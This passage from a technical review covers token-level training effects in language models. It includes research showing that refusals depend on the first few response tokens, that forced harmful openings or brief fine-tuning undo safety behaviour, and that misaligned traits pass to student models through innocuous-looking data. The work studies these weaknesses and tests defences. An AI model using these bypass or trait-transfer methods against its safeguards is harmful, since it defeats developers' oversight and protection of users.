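4. They train the model on the average loss over the critical tokens.

If the model still gets the right answer after "determine" replaces "calculate", "calculate" is not critical. This test uses two greedy continuations per token instead of 64 rollouts, and labelling 1,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B took half an hour on eight GPUs.

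Ruan and colleagues compared CFT with ordinary SFT on the same solutions, and with training on an equal number of tokens chosen by entropy or by the attention they receive. The table gives average accuracy in percent over eleven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Critical tokens | Before training | SFT | By entropy | By attention | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
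| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 38.6 | 42.3 |

CFT had the highest average score for every model, but its gain over SFT ranged from 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model scored lower with CFT than with SFT on six of the eleven benchmarks. Without TabMWP, a benchmark of word problems with tables, its average would also be slightly lower with CFT than with SFT.

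The researchers tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size for each method and used the best, so a poorly chosen learning rate for SFT is unlikely to explain the difference. The models in the entropy and attention columns serve as controls because they were trained on the same number of tokens. Their results suggest that training on fewer tokens accounts for part of the gain in the Qwen2.5 models and none of it in the others. These results call for caution because the two Qwen2.5-7B controls score within 0.3 points of each other on all eleven benchmarks, which would be surprising if they had trained on substantially different tokens.

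### What the counterfactual test selects

CFT's critical tokens are mostly not pivotal tokens. Step 2 measures how much the solution relies on a token by forcing the model to write other tokens in its place, including ones it may rarely choose. In Qwen2.5-7B, the critical tokens had an average probability of 0.905, and the others 0.904. Writing a token with a probability of 0.905 can change the probability of success by at most 0.095. The two groups also had similar entropy, which helps explain why selecting by entropy gave different results.

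More than 80% of the critical tokens in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions were numbers, which is unsurprising, since a wrong digit usually makes the final answer wrong. Ruan and colleagues therefore also tried training only on numbers, critical or not. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell between that of SFT and CFT, so training on numbers alone gives some of CFT's benefit. In Llama-3.1-8B, where words make up about a quarter of the critical tokens, it did much worse than SFT.

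A looser definition, which counts a token as critical if either replacement fails, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 57.2%. This broader set of tokens still gives 4.4 of the 6.4 points that CFT gains over SFT, so the exact choice of tokens matters somewhat. Ruan and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen tokens.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. CFT raised Qwen2.5-7B from 12.0% to 30.1% on a college mathematics benchmark, even though the training data contained only grade-school problems that the model could already solve. The training probably made the model better at using what it already knew, for example by finishing its solutions or giving answers in a form the grading program accepts.

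### Effects on output diversity

CFT computes no loss at the replaceable positions, so it should leave more variety in the output than ordinary SFT. Ruan and colleagues sampled up to 20 solutions per problem and found a higher pass@k after CFT than after SFT in all models on both GSM8K and MATH, though the advantage was smaller on MATH.

Both kinds of fine-tuned model also served as starting points for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The CFT models had higher entropy throughout. On GSM8K, the SFT models caught up around step 30 but then levelled off, while the CFT models continued to improve after 90 to 100 steps.

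These results are clearer evidence for masking than for CFT's choice of tokens. Training on any 8% of the tokens constrains the rest less and would probably preserve some variety. The diversity experiments compare CFT only with SFT, not with the entropy and attention selections.

Masking also helped when a model trained on another model's solutions. When OLMo2-7B trained on every token of solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B, its average accuracy was 4.7 points lower than after SFT on its own solutions. Training on only 15% of the tokens in those solutions closed this gap. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so Ruan and colleagues could not copy the labels across. Instead, they chose the tokens whose probability had risen most in a model already trained with CFT.

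### Reinforcement learning on high-entropy tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In each batch, they computed the entropy at every position and kept the loss only for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. They still divided the loss by the total number of tokens, so each selected token kept its usual weight. The table compares training on all tokens with training on the top 20%.

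| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

Masking made little difference to the 8B model. The 32B model gained 7.71 points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 11 points equals about three more problems solved. On the other four benchmarks, the 32B model gained between 0.1 and 2.9 points. It also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, even though it was trained only on mathematics.

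Wang and colleagues also varied the share of tokens used for training. The 8B model performed similarly with the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens by entropy. The larger models performed slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse with all tokens. Training the 8B model on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy markedly reduced its performance.

That last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because low-entropy tokens contribute little to training anyway. The study by Huang and colleagues showed that the gradient from a sampled token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Suppose the sampled tokens have an average probability of 0.5 in the top 20% by entropy and 0.98 elsewhere. The top 20% then contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the rest 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, so the top 20% account for 86% of the total gradient size. With these invented but plausible numbers,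 we would expect training on the top 20% to roughly match full training, and training on the rest to do worse, even if high-entropy tokens had no special role in reasoning.

The calculation also makes step size an unlikely explanation for the gains in the larger models, since masking removes only a small part of the gradient. But the calculation doesn't explain why removing that part would help. Wang and colleagues suggest that it helps the model keep exploring more varied solutions, because the model's average entropy was higher when it trained on the top 20% of tokens than when it trained on the top 10%, the top 50% or all of them.

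### Entropy and length as explanations

If exploration is responsible, keeping entropy high without selecting tokens might also work. Wang and colleagues argue that an entropy bonus at every position is a poor substitute because it also makes the model less certain where it should be certain. They prefer DAPO's higher limit on probability increases, which mainly affects high-entropy tokens. Both of their main training conditions already include that limit, so the mask adds a benefit beyond that of the limit.

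Longer answers are another possible cause. Masking lengthened the average response by 24% for the 32B model, 37% for the 8B model and 61% for the 14B model. Length alone is not sufficient, because the 8B model gained almost nothing from its longer answers, but it may still contribute in models that can use the extra text to check their work. When Wang and colleagues continued training the 32B model with a limit of about 29,700 tokens instead of 20,480, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5% to 68.1%. Longer responses also take more compute, so masking would have a smaller advantage in a comparison at equal compute.

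Their main experiments don't include training on a random 20% of tokens. If random masking also raised entropy, length and accuracy, the choice of tokens would matter less than leaving many out. Meng and colleagues' experiment with weights based on divergence gives some reason to suspect this, because two opposite weightings beat standard DAPO by almost the same amount.

Evidence from other model families is limited. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems at first and often repeated itself, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. Training on the top 20% of tokens then gave a higher AIME 2024 score than training on all tokens, again with longer responses. But both scores were low, and the researchers consider this result less convincing. It also isn't fully independent of Qwen, because the fine-tuning data came from a Qwen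 model.

The base model largely determines which positions the mask selects. After 1,360 steps of ordinary DAPO training on Qwen3-14B, 86.7% of the top-20% positions were the same as in the base model. The mask therefore focuses training on positions where the base model was already uncertain, which may be a disadvantage where the model is confident and wrong. Meng and colleagues found that DAPO training on all tokens sometimes reverses such confident choices.

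### Rare tokens and noisy updates

RLVR rewards whole responses, so it also rewards harmless slips in correct ones, and by the same gradient formula the rarest slips produce the largest gradients. If the model writes a stray foreign word with probability 0.001 in a solution that still succeeds, training pushes it strongly towards that word at that position, and may do the same after similar prefixes because they share weights. These pushes should mostly cancel over many responses, because the word also appears in failed ones. A single batch has too few examples for them to cancel, so rare tokens make the updates noisier.

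DAPO limits the damage by clipping. Once a token's probability has risen by 28% within a round of updates, training on that token stops raising it. A probability of 0.001 can therefore rise only to about 0.0013 in this way, although changes at other positions can still move it further. Clipping also slows the learning of useful rare tokens.

An entropy mask excludes from training the positions where the model is nearly certain of the next token, even when it happens to write an improbable one. Such tokens are often mistakes. The mask keeps rare tokens at high-entropy positions, where they are more likely to be reasonable alternatives. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found training the 32B model more stable with the mask. Training on everything except the rare tokens at low-entropy positions would test whether the stability comes from removing those tokens or from better exploration.

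### Relaxing the KL penalty where the model is unsure

Reinforcement learning often penalizes a model for diverging from its pre-trained version, to protect abilities such as writing fluent text. The penalty is proportional to the average of ln(π(w) / π_old(w)), where π(w) and π_old(w) are the probabilities that the current and pre-trained models give to token w. This also discourages change at positions where the model needs to change. If training raises the right token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, writing that token incurs a penalty of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, before multiplying by the penalty's strength.

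Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weaken the penalty where the pre-trained model was uncertain. They multiply it at each position by

Jᵝ, with J = (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H is the pre-trained model's entropy at that position and H_max is the highest possible entropy. J is close to 1 where the model was certain and lower where it was not. A larger exponent β relaxes the penalty more at uncertain positions.

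They tested this on addition with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model first learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step in a fixed format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct sums with eight-digit numbers. Its typical mistake was to treat the longer number as if it had fewer digits, which happened at a few predictable tokens. Whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was wrong too. J was on average 0.13 lower at these tokens than at the others. If J is 1 elsewhere and 0.87 at these tokens, an exponent of 10 reduces the penalty on them to about a quarter, since 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25.

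The model with the relaxed penalty learned the longer additions significantly better than one with the standard penalty. In the examples Vassoyan and colleagues show, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high with the relaxed penalty, while with the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level. The advantage held over a wide range of exponents. A uniformly weaker penalty would also let the model's predictions at critical tokens change more, so the size of the advantage depends partly on how well the researchers tuned the strength of the standard penalty.

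Vassoyan and colleagues point out that their small model and artificial task limit how far the result applies. Their method also doesn't help when the pre-trained model is confident but wrong, because the KL penalty stays at full strength there. DAPO, which Wang and colleagues used, has no KL penalty to relax.

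## Safety behaviour that depends on the first few tokens

Developers often teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on example refusals hundreds of tokens long. The loss weights these tokens equally, but much of the resulting change in the model's token choices is in the first few. Whether the model refuses can then depend on how its response begins. Further fine-tuning that changes how the model begins its responses can weaken the refusals, even when the new training data is harmless.

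### Refusal as a choice of opening

The account comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers then made the base models, which have had no safety training, begin their responses with phrases like these. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful.

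| Base model | Free choice of opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Without a prescribed opening, the safety-trained versions score 0% and 2.1%. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal, and safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making the model start one.

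The probability of a harmful response h to a request x is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can make harmful answers that begin with a compliant opening rare by lowering only the probability of that opening. Suppose training lowers this probability from 70% to 1%, but the model still gives a harmful answer 95% of the time after such an opening. Harmful answers that begin this way then fall from about 67% of responses to about 1%.

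When a model is almost certain to open with a refusal, that opening is critical only in the sense that a different one would change the rest of the response. People can exploit this dependence to bypass the model's refusals.

### Where aligned and base models differ

To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions and computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base models at every position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than afterwards. Meng and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison for reasoning.

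When its response began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens. Even with 40 tokens, 43% of continuations were not rated harmful, so the opening is probably not the only safeguard, though some of these continuations may have been too vague for the judge to rate as harmful.

Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration of safety behaviour in the first few tokens to the training data. People who write example refusals don't normally start to comply and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a compliant opening from which it could learn to switch to refusing.

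Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. They measured the probabilities that the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign to the tokens of existing refusals and harmful answers. In both kinds of text, these probabilities rise sharply after the first few tokens. Tokens that are already probable produce small gradients, so training changes the model's predictions less at later positions.

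Their proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the factor 1 − p is still half its maximum, so the proof alone can't explain why hundreds of later tokens would have so little effect. Averaging over examples may explain more. After a given prefix, SFT pushes a token's logit by the share of training responses that continue with that token, minus the model's probability for it. If 95% of refusals begin with "I" and the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05, the average push is 0.90. If half of the refusals later use "request" and half use "question", and the base model already gives each word a probability of 0.5, the pushes cancel.

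*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens are context for all later ones, so the loss at many positions affects how the model processes those early tokens. But this is true of any training text, and SFT on another model's reasoning still changed Qwen2.5-32B's choices throughout the response.

### Losing refusals in six steps

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, a small amount of training could undo them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful responses on their test set rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the model's next-token distributions changed most there.

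The researchers tested two remedies. The first trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Each example contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal, and the loss covers only the refusal. The harmful beginning is omitted half of the time and is otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long. The researchers trained the model on 256 such examples and, to preserve its other behaviour, on ordinary instructions with its own original answers.

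After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases when the response began with five harmful tokens, and in 4.5% when it began with 40. The divergence from the base model also increased at later positions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training gave only limited protection against fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, which still raised the harmful share to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model.

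### Holding the first five tokens in place

The second remedy changes the loss used in later fine-tuning, so that the model can learn a new task without moving far from its original opening. The gradient for each token has a weight of

2σ(β × [log p_original(w) − log p_new(w)]).

The weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes token w more probable than it was originally. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the second to fifth, and 0.89 after that.

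With this constraint, Llama gave harmful responses in 4.6% of cases after training on the 100 harmful examples, instead of 88.9%. For Gemma, the rate fell from 81.6% to 1.9%. Constraining every position equally worked less well. In Llama, a weak constraint at every position (β = 0.1) left the rate of harmful responses at 86.2%. A strong one (β = 2) reduced it to 0.5%, but when Llama was fine-tuned on GSM8K with that setting, it solved only 2.1% of the problems. With the strong constraint on early tokens only, it solved 37.4%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

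Part of the benefit comes from a warm-up, which keeps the first ten updates small. The constraint has no effect at the first update, when the original and new probabilities are equal, so large early updates can do damage before it starts to work. With the constraint but no warm-up, the share of harmful responses after training on harmful examples was 29.1%. The warm-up alone did not help (89.4%).

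### Finding safety tokens in the vocabulary

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrain particular words instead of particular positions. Their method, PACT, first finds "safety tokens":

1. The aligned model answers a set of harmful questions.
2. At every position in these answers, the aligned and base models each compute a next-token distribution.
3. For every entry in the vocabulary, the researchers subtract the base model's probability from the aligned model's and average the difference over all positions and answers.
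4. They keep the 50 entries with the largest average difference.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top ten include "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "provide" and "cannot". The procedure doesn't use harmless questions for comparison, so it may also select tokens that belong to the aligned model's general style. Averaging over positions can also favour tokens with small differences throughout a response over tokens with a large difference at one position. Suppose a refusal has 100 tokens, and the aligned model gives "I" a probability 0.8 higher at the first position only. The average difference for "I" is 0.008, which is smaller than for a token whose probability is 0.01 higher at every position.

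To test the list, Wang and colleagues raised the logits of all 50 tokens by 5 while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests. The share of harmful responses fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, compared with 35.0% when they raised 50 random tokens instead. But adding 5 multiplies a token's odds against the unboosted tokens by about 150, and a response too garbled to be harmful would also count as safe. Forbidding the 50 tokens raised the harmful share only to 41.5%. The 33.5% baseline suggests that this was the base model, because the aligned version scored 3% on the same benchmark. The test therefore shows that boosting these tokens can steer a model away from harmful answers, but not that the aligned model's refusals depend on them.

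### How the token-level constraint works

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

L = L_task + 3 × KL(P‖Q).

P is the original aligned model's distribution over the 50 safety tokens, with extra weight for tokens with larger average differences. Q is the new model's distribution over the same tokens. The penalty is averaged over all positions in the answer and does not cover other tokens. If both distributions are rescaled to add up to 1, as the description suggests, the penalty constrains the safety tokens' relative probabilities but not their total probability. Even so, the safety tokens' logits at the first four positions stayed much closer to their original values with PACT than without it.

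A harmful training example creates another problem. After reading the beginning of a harmful answer, the original model may itself give refusal words a low probability, which makes it a poor guide. PACT therefore mixes its logits with those it produces when it sees the answer so far but not the user's request:

z = (1 − c) × z_with request + c × z_without request.

The share c depends on how widely probability is spread over the safety tokens. Let I be the fraction of these 50 tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. Then c = σ(I_new − I_without request), where I_new comes from the model in training and I_without request comes from the original model run without the request. Because I lies between 0 and 1, c stays between 0.27 and 0.73. The method reduces c at later positions.

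### What the constraint preserved, and at what cost

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models from three families on 4,500 GSM8K problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. Each cell in the table gives GSM8K accuracy and then the percentage of harmful responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues' constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
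| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 / 7.0 | 81.7 / 94.5 | 56.0 / 80.0 | 80.9 / 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4 / 9.5 | 75.6 / 87.0 | 77.6 / 78.5 | 75.8 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 42.8 / 16.0 | 46.4 / 77.0 | 43.7 / 34.5 | 44.2 / 4.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.5 / 0.0 | 75.7 / 86.0 | 78.6 / 42.5 | 79.8 / 14.5 |

PACT preserved refusals far better than ordinary fine-tuning in all four models, though Qwen and Gemma still gave more harmful responses than before fine-tuning. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PACT lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for the smallest model and 0.8 points for Qwen, and raised it for the other two. The constraint on early positions did much worse here than in Qi and colleagues' own tests, which used different models and a different fine-tuning method.

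The researchers varied the share of harmful data only for Qwen2.5-7B on AGNEWS, where the task is to sort news articles by topic.

| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9 / 8.0 | 88.6 / 6.0 |
| 5% | 91.2 / 93.0 | 89.6 / 9.0 |
| 10% | 89.9 / 95.0 | 89.1 / 13.5 |

PACT lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points, and the drop was largest with no harmful data, when there was almost nothing to protect against. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive reviews from negative ones, accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Training also took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory. None of these tests measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. A constraint that favours refusal words could plausibly make those refusals more common.

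Choosing the tokens accounts for only part of the benefit. On AGNEWS with 10% harmful data, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench score at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the score to 69.0%, then weighting those tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and finally adding the original model's predictions without the request lowered it to 10.5%. The researchers don't report that last step with the whole vocabulary, so the choice of tokens may matter less than the added predictions. Constraining up to 1,600 tokens also worked about as well as constraining 50.

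### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the developer doesn't intend it to. Qi and colleagues measured the percentage of harmful responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after training it on three harmless tasks. The percentage was 1.5% before training.

| Task | Ordinary | With warm-up | With constraint | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing chats | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
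| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Most of the damage occurred early. After ten updates on chat summaries, the harmful share was already 22.1%, and it rose only to 25.5% over more than 600 updates in that run. Qi and colleagues suggest that the openings of the training answers are responsible. The aligned model tends to begin a helpful answer with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training answers start directly with the summary or query. This mismatch produces large gradients at the first tokens, which can also change how refusals begin because the weights are shared.

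The warm-up prevented most of the damage without reducing performance on the tasks. This supports the idea that large early updates cause the damage, but doesn't show that the opening tokens are the reason. Masking those tokens from the loss, without a warm-up, would test this more directly. The recovery training described above also helped: after fine-tuning on chat summaries, 2.1% of responses were harmful.

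The risk varies between models and datasets. Gemma's share of harmful responses never rose above 2.9% on the same three tasks, though Qi and colleagues trained it with a quarter of the learning rate. Wang and colleagues saw almost no change in Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on harmless news articles, while *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Earlier work cited in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that the choice of harmless examples matters too. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) selects individual tokens within the examples. On harmless data, this preserved safety in Llama-3-8B-Instruct better than selecting whole examples did, and gave better results on the new task. Because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, it makes sense for developers to test them again after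 any fine-tuning.

### Newer models and models that reason first

Safety behaviour in models newer than Llama 2 is also concentrated in the first few tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models from six families, including DeepSeek and gpt-oss, refuse at the start of a response but often fail to stop once a harmful answer has begun. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn restored refusals almost every time, even after thousands of harmful tokens. The models can therefore still recognize a harmful request late in a response, but usually don't refuse without a cue.

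A reasoning model can write hundreds of tokens before it has to refuse or comply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) sampled several pieces of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests, and several answers for each piece. Answers to the same request were much more consistent when they followed the same reasoning, so the decision was not always made before the reasoning began. They then took 32 requests per model whose outcome varied with the reasoning, and regenerated the text from successive sentences. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. For one request, the model refused in all 15 continuations of an opening that described the request as someone else's question, but nearly always complied after an opening that took up the question as its own. In GPT-OSS-20B, which has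 explicit safety training for its reasoning, the outcome was determined more gradually.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found an even earlier signal in four reasoning models. A simple classifier given the hidden state at the first token of reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, although the token itself predicted almost nothing. After the first 20% of the reasoning, repeated samples of the answer rarely disagreed, and about 74% of the apparent changes of mind in the text came when at least 95% of sampled answers already agreed. These results cover many requests with an obvious answer, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests whose outcome was undecided. Together, the studies suggest that the request determines whether the model refuses in most cases, and that the early reasoning determines it in many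 of the others.

The first token can still have a large effect when the model doesn't choose it. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, made two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 begin their reasoning with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety". Harmful responses fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Longer safety phrases were mostly no better. Replacing the word with a learned vector reduced the rates further, to 2.2% and 4.8% respectively, but errors on a test of excessive refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model. The 8B model also solved four fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. The same kind of vector trained for the beginning of the prompt did not reduce harmful responses.

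### Later tokens and signals inside the network

Refusal can also fail at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to read a "refusal score" from the hidden state at each position. In reasoning models with poor safety, the score stayed high through most of the reasoning and fell sharply at the last few reasoning tokens, which are mostly fixed formatting. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. The researchers reduced harmful responses to below 10% by switching off a small set of attention heads that lowered the score, about 3% by their count. Ending the reasoning early also made refusals more common, so the later text affects the outcome in these models.

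Yang and colleagues locate the drop at the first generated token, although both studies include the same distilled 7B and 8B models. The two studies measure different signals. Yang and colleagues use directions associated with refusal in related chat models, while Yin and colleagues use a classifier trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. That classifier may partly detect a harmful topic, which could stay detectable throughout the reasoning even if the model was never going to refuse. The interventions are better evidence than the curves, and they show that both the start and the end of the reasoning can affect refusal.

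Different training can also spread the change over more tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and the model's divergence from the base model stays high at later positions on harmful requests but low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before a token that decides how to respond. The divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near that token and then fades. The response still depends on a small part of the text, but no longer on its first few words.

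## Hidden traits passed on through a few training tokens

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can also give a model a new trait. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from text generated by a teacher model, even though the text never mentions that trait. The trait must therefore reach the student through the teacher's choice of ordinary tokens. Later work attributes most of the effect to a small share of these tokens.

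### The owl experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. The researchers discard every response that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
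4. They fine-tune the student, a copy of the same model without that system prompt, on the remaining responses.
5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment, students of the teacher that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and written mathematical reasoning also transferred traits. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

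### A shared origin

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated it in a small image classifier, and Madl repeats the experiment in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026). The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits and has a few extra outputs that its training ignores. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to reproduce those extra outputs on random noise, yet it recognizes digits well above chance. When the two share starting weights, imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs can move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's moved.

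Transfer is much weaker between different language models. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on one another's number sequences. For each student, they selected the quarter of the sequences that its own probabilities associated most strongly with owls. Even so, the students named owls in only 0.8% to 2.1% of answers, compared with 6.8% to 29.3% when the teacher was the same model.

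Gisler and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 study by Draganov and colleagues that found that a trait can transfer between different base models through ordinary prose, although the filtering left some associations with the trait. Madl found that a preference for a single token can also transfer without shared starting weights.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, where teachers with different biases would choose differently. You can find these tokens by giving the prefixes of an owl teacher's response to copies of the model with other favourite animals and comparing the next tokens they choose. If the owl, cat and dog teachers all choose 1 as the next digit, that 1 is not a divergence token. If the owl and cat teachers then choose 7 but the dog teacher chooses 2, the 7 is a divergence token. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*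 (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes these positions as sparse.

Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred when they restricted the loss to divergence tokens. Liu and colleagues found that masking those tokens and training on the rest weakened the transfer, while Nief and colleagues found that this eliminated the transfer. The difference matters for using masking as a defence.

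The result makes sense if the teachers decode greedily. Where they all choose the same token, that token contains no information about which animal the teacher prefers. With sampling, this is only approximately true. Two teachers may both give 7 the highest probability, but one gives it 0.60 and the other 0.40. That position would not count as a divergence position, but thousands of samples would reveal the difference, so some of the trait could survive masking.

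Schrodi and colleagues also traced the effect to the network's early layers, and Nief and colleagues found something similar using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. Every training example for their Qwen students included the default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". Switching on the added matrices only at the word "Qwen", and only in the feed-forward blocks of the first half of the network, recovered the effect, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little of it. Training had made "Qwen" a critical token in the prompt, although the word has nothing to do with animals.

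### Entangled tokens

Zur and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, token entanglement. Because the vocabulary has far more entries than the hidden state has dimensions, the output vectors of different tokens can't all be independent. A hidden state that raises the probability of "owl" may therefore also raise the probability of an unrelated number such as "087". A student that learns to write "087" more often would then become more likely to write "owl".

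The main evidence against this account, reported by Blank and colleagues, is that the trait still transferred when Schrodi and colleagues trained only on tokens not entangled with it. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) notes that a "link" between an animal and a number can mean four things. Their probabilities may rise together, their output vectors may be similar, the animal may be readable from a hidden state, or that hidden state may control the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Tokenization can also distort the results. In two Qwen models, the link appeared to reverse for numbers made of several tokens, but the reversal disappeared when the comparison used only numbers of the same length.

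Madl's results support a narrower version of entanglement. He masked a single-token company or product name from the loss, yet the student's probability for that name on new text rose to 0.40 on average. In one model, removing the overlap between the name's output vector and those of neighbouring tokens nearly eliminated the transfer, while a random edit of the same size did not. The neighbouring tokens, which often have related meanings, stayed in the training signal in these experiments, so the trait could transfer more directly than it could through numbers. A tendency to agree with the user transferred mainly through the rest of the network. Entanglement can therefore carry some traits, but subliminal learning doesn't require it.

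### How a small shift can produce sparse differences

Blank and colleagues explain how the student acquires the trait. The teacher's system prompt acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's hidden states. When they removed this vector while the teacher generated data, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Fine-tuning gave the student a closely aligned vector, and cancelling the change along that vector removed more than half of the trait.

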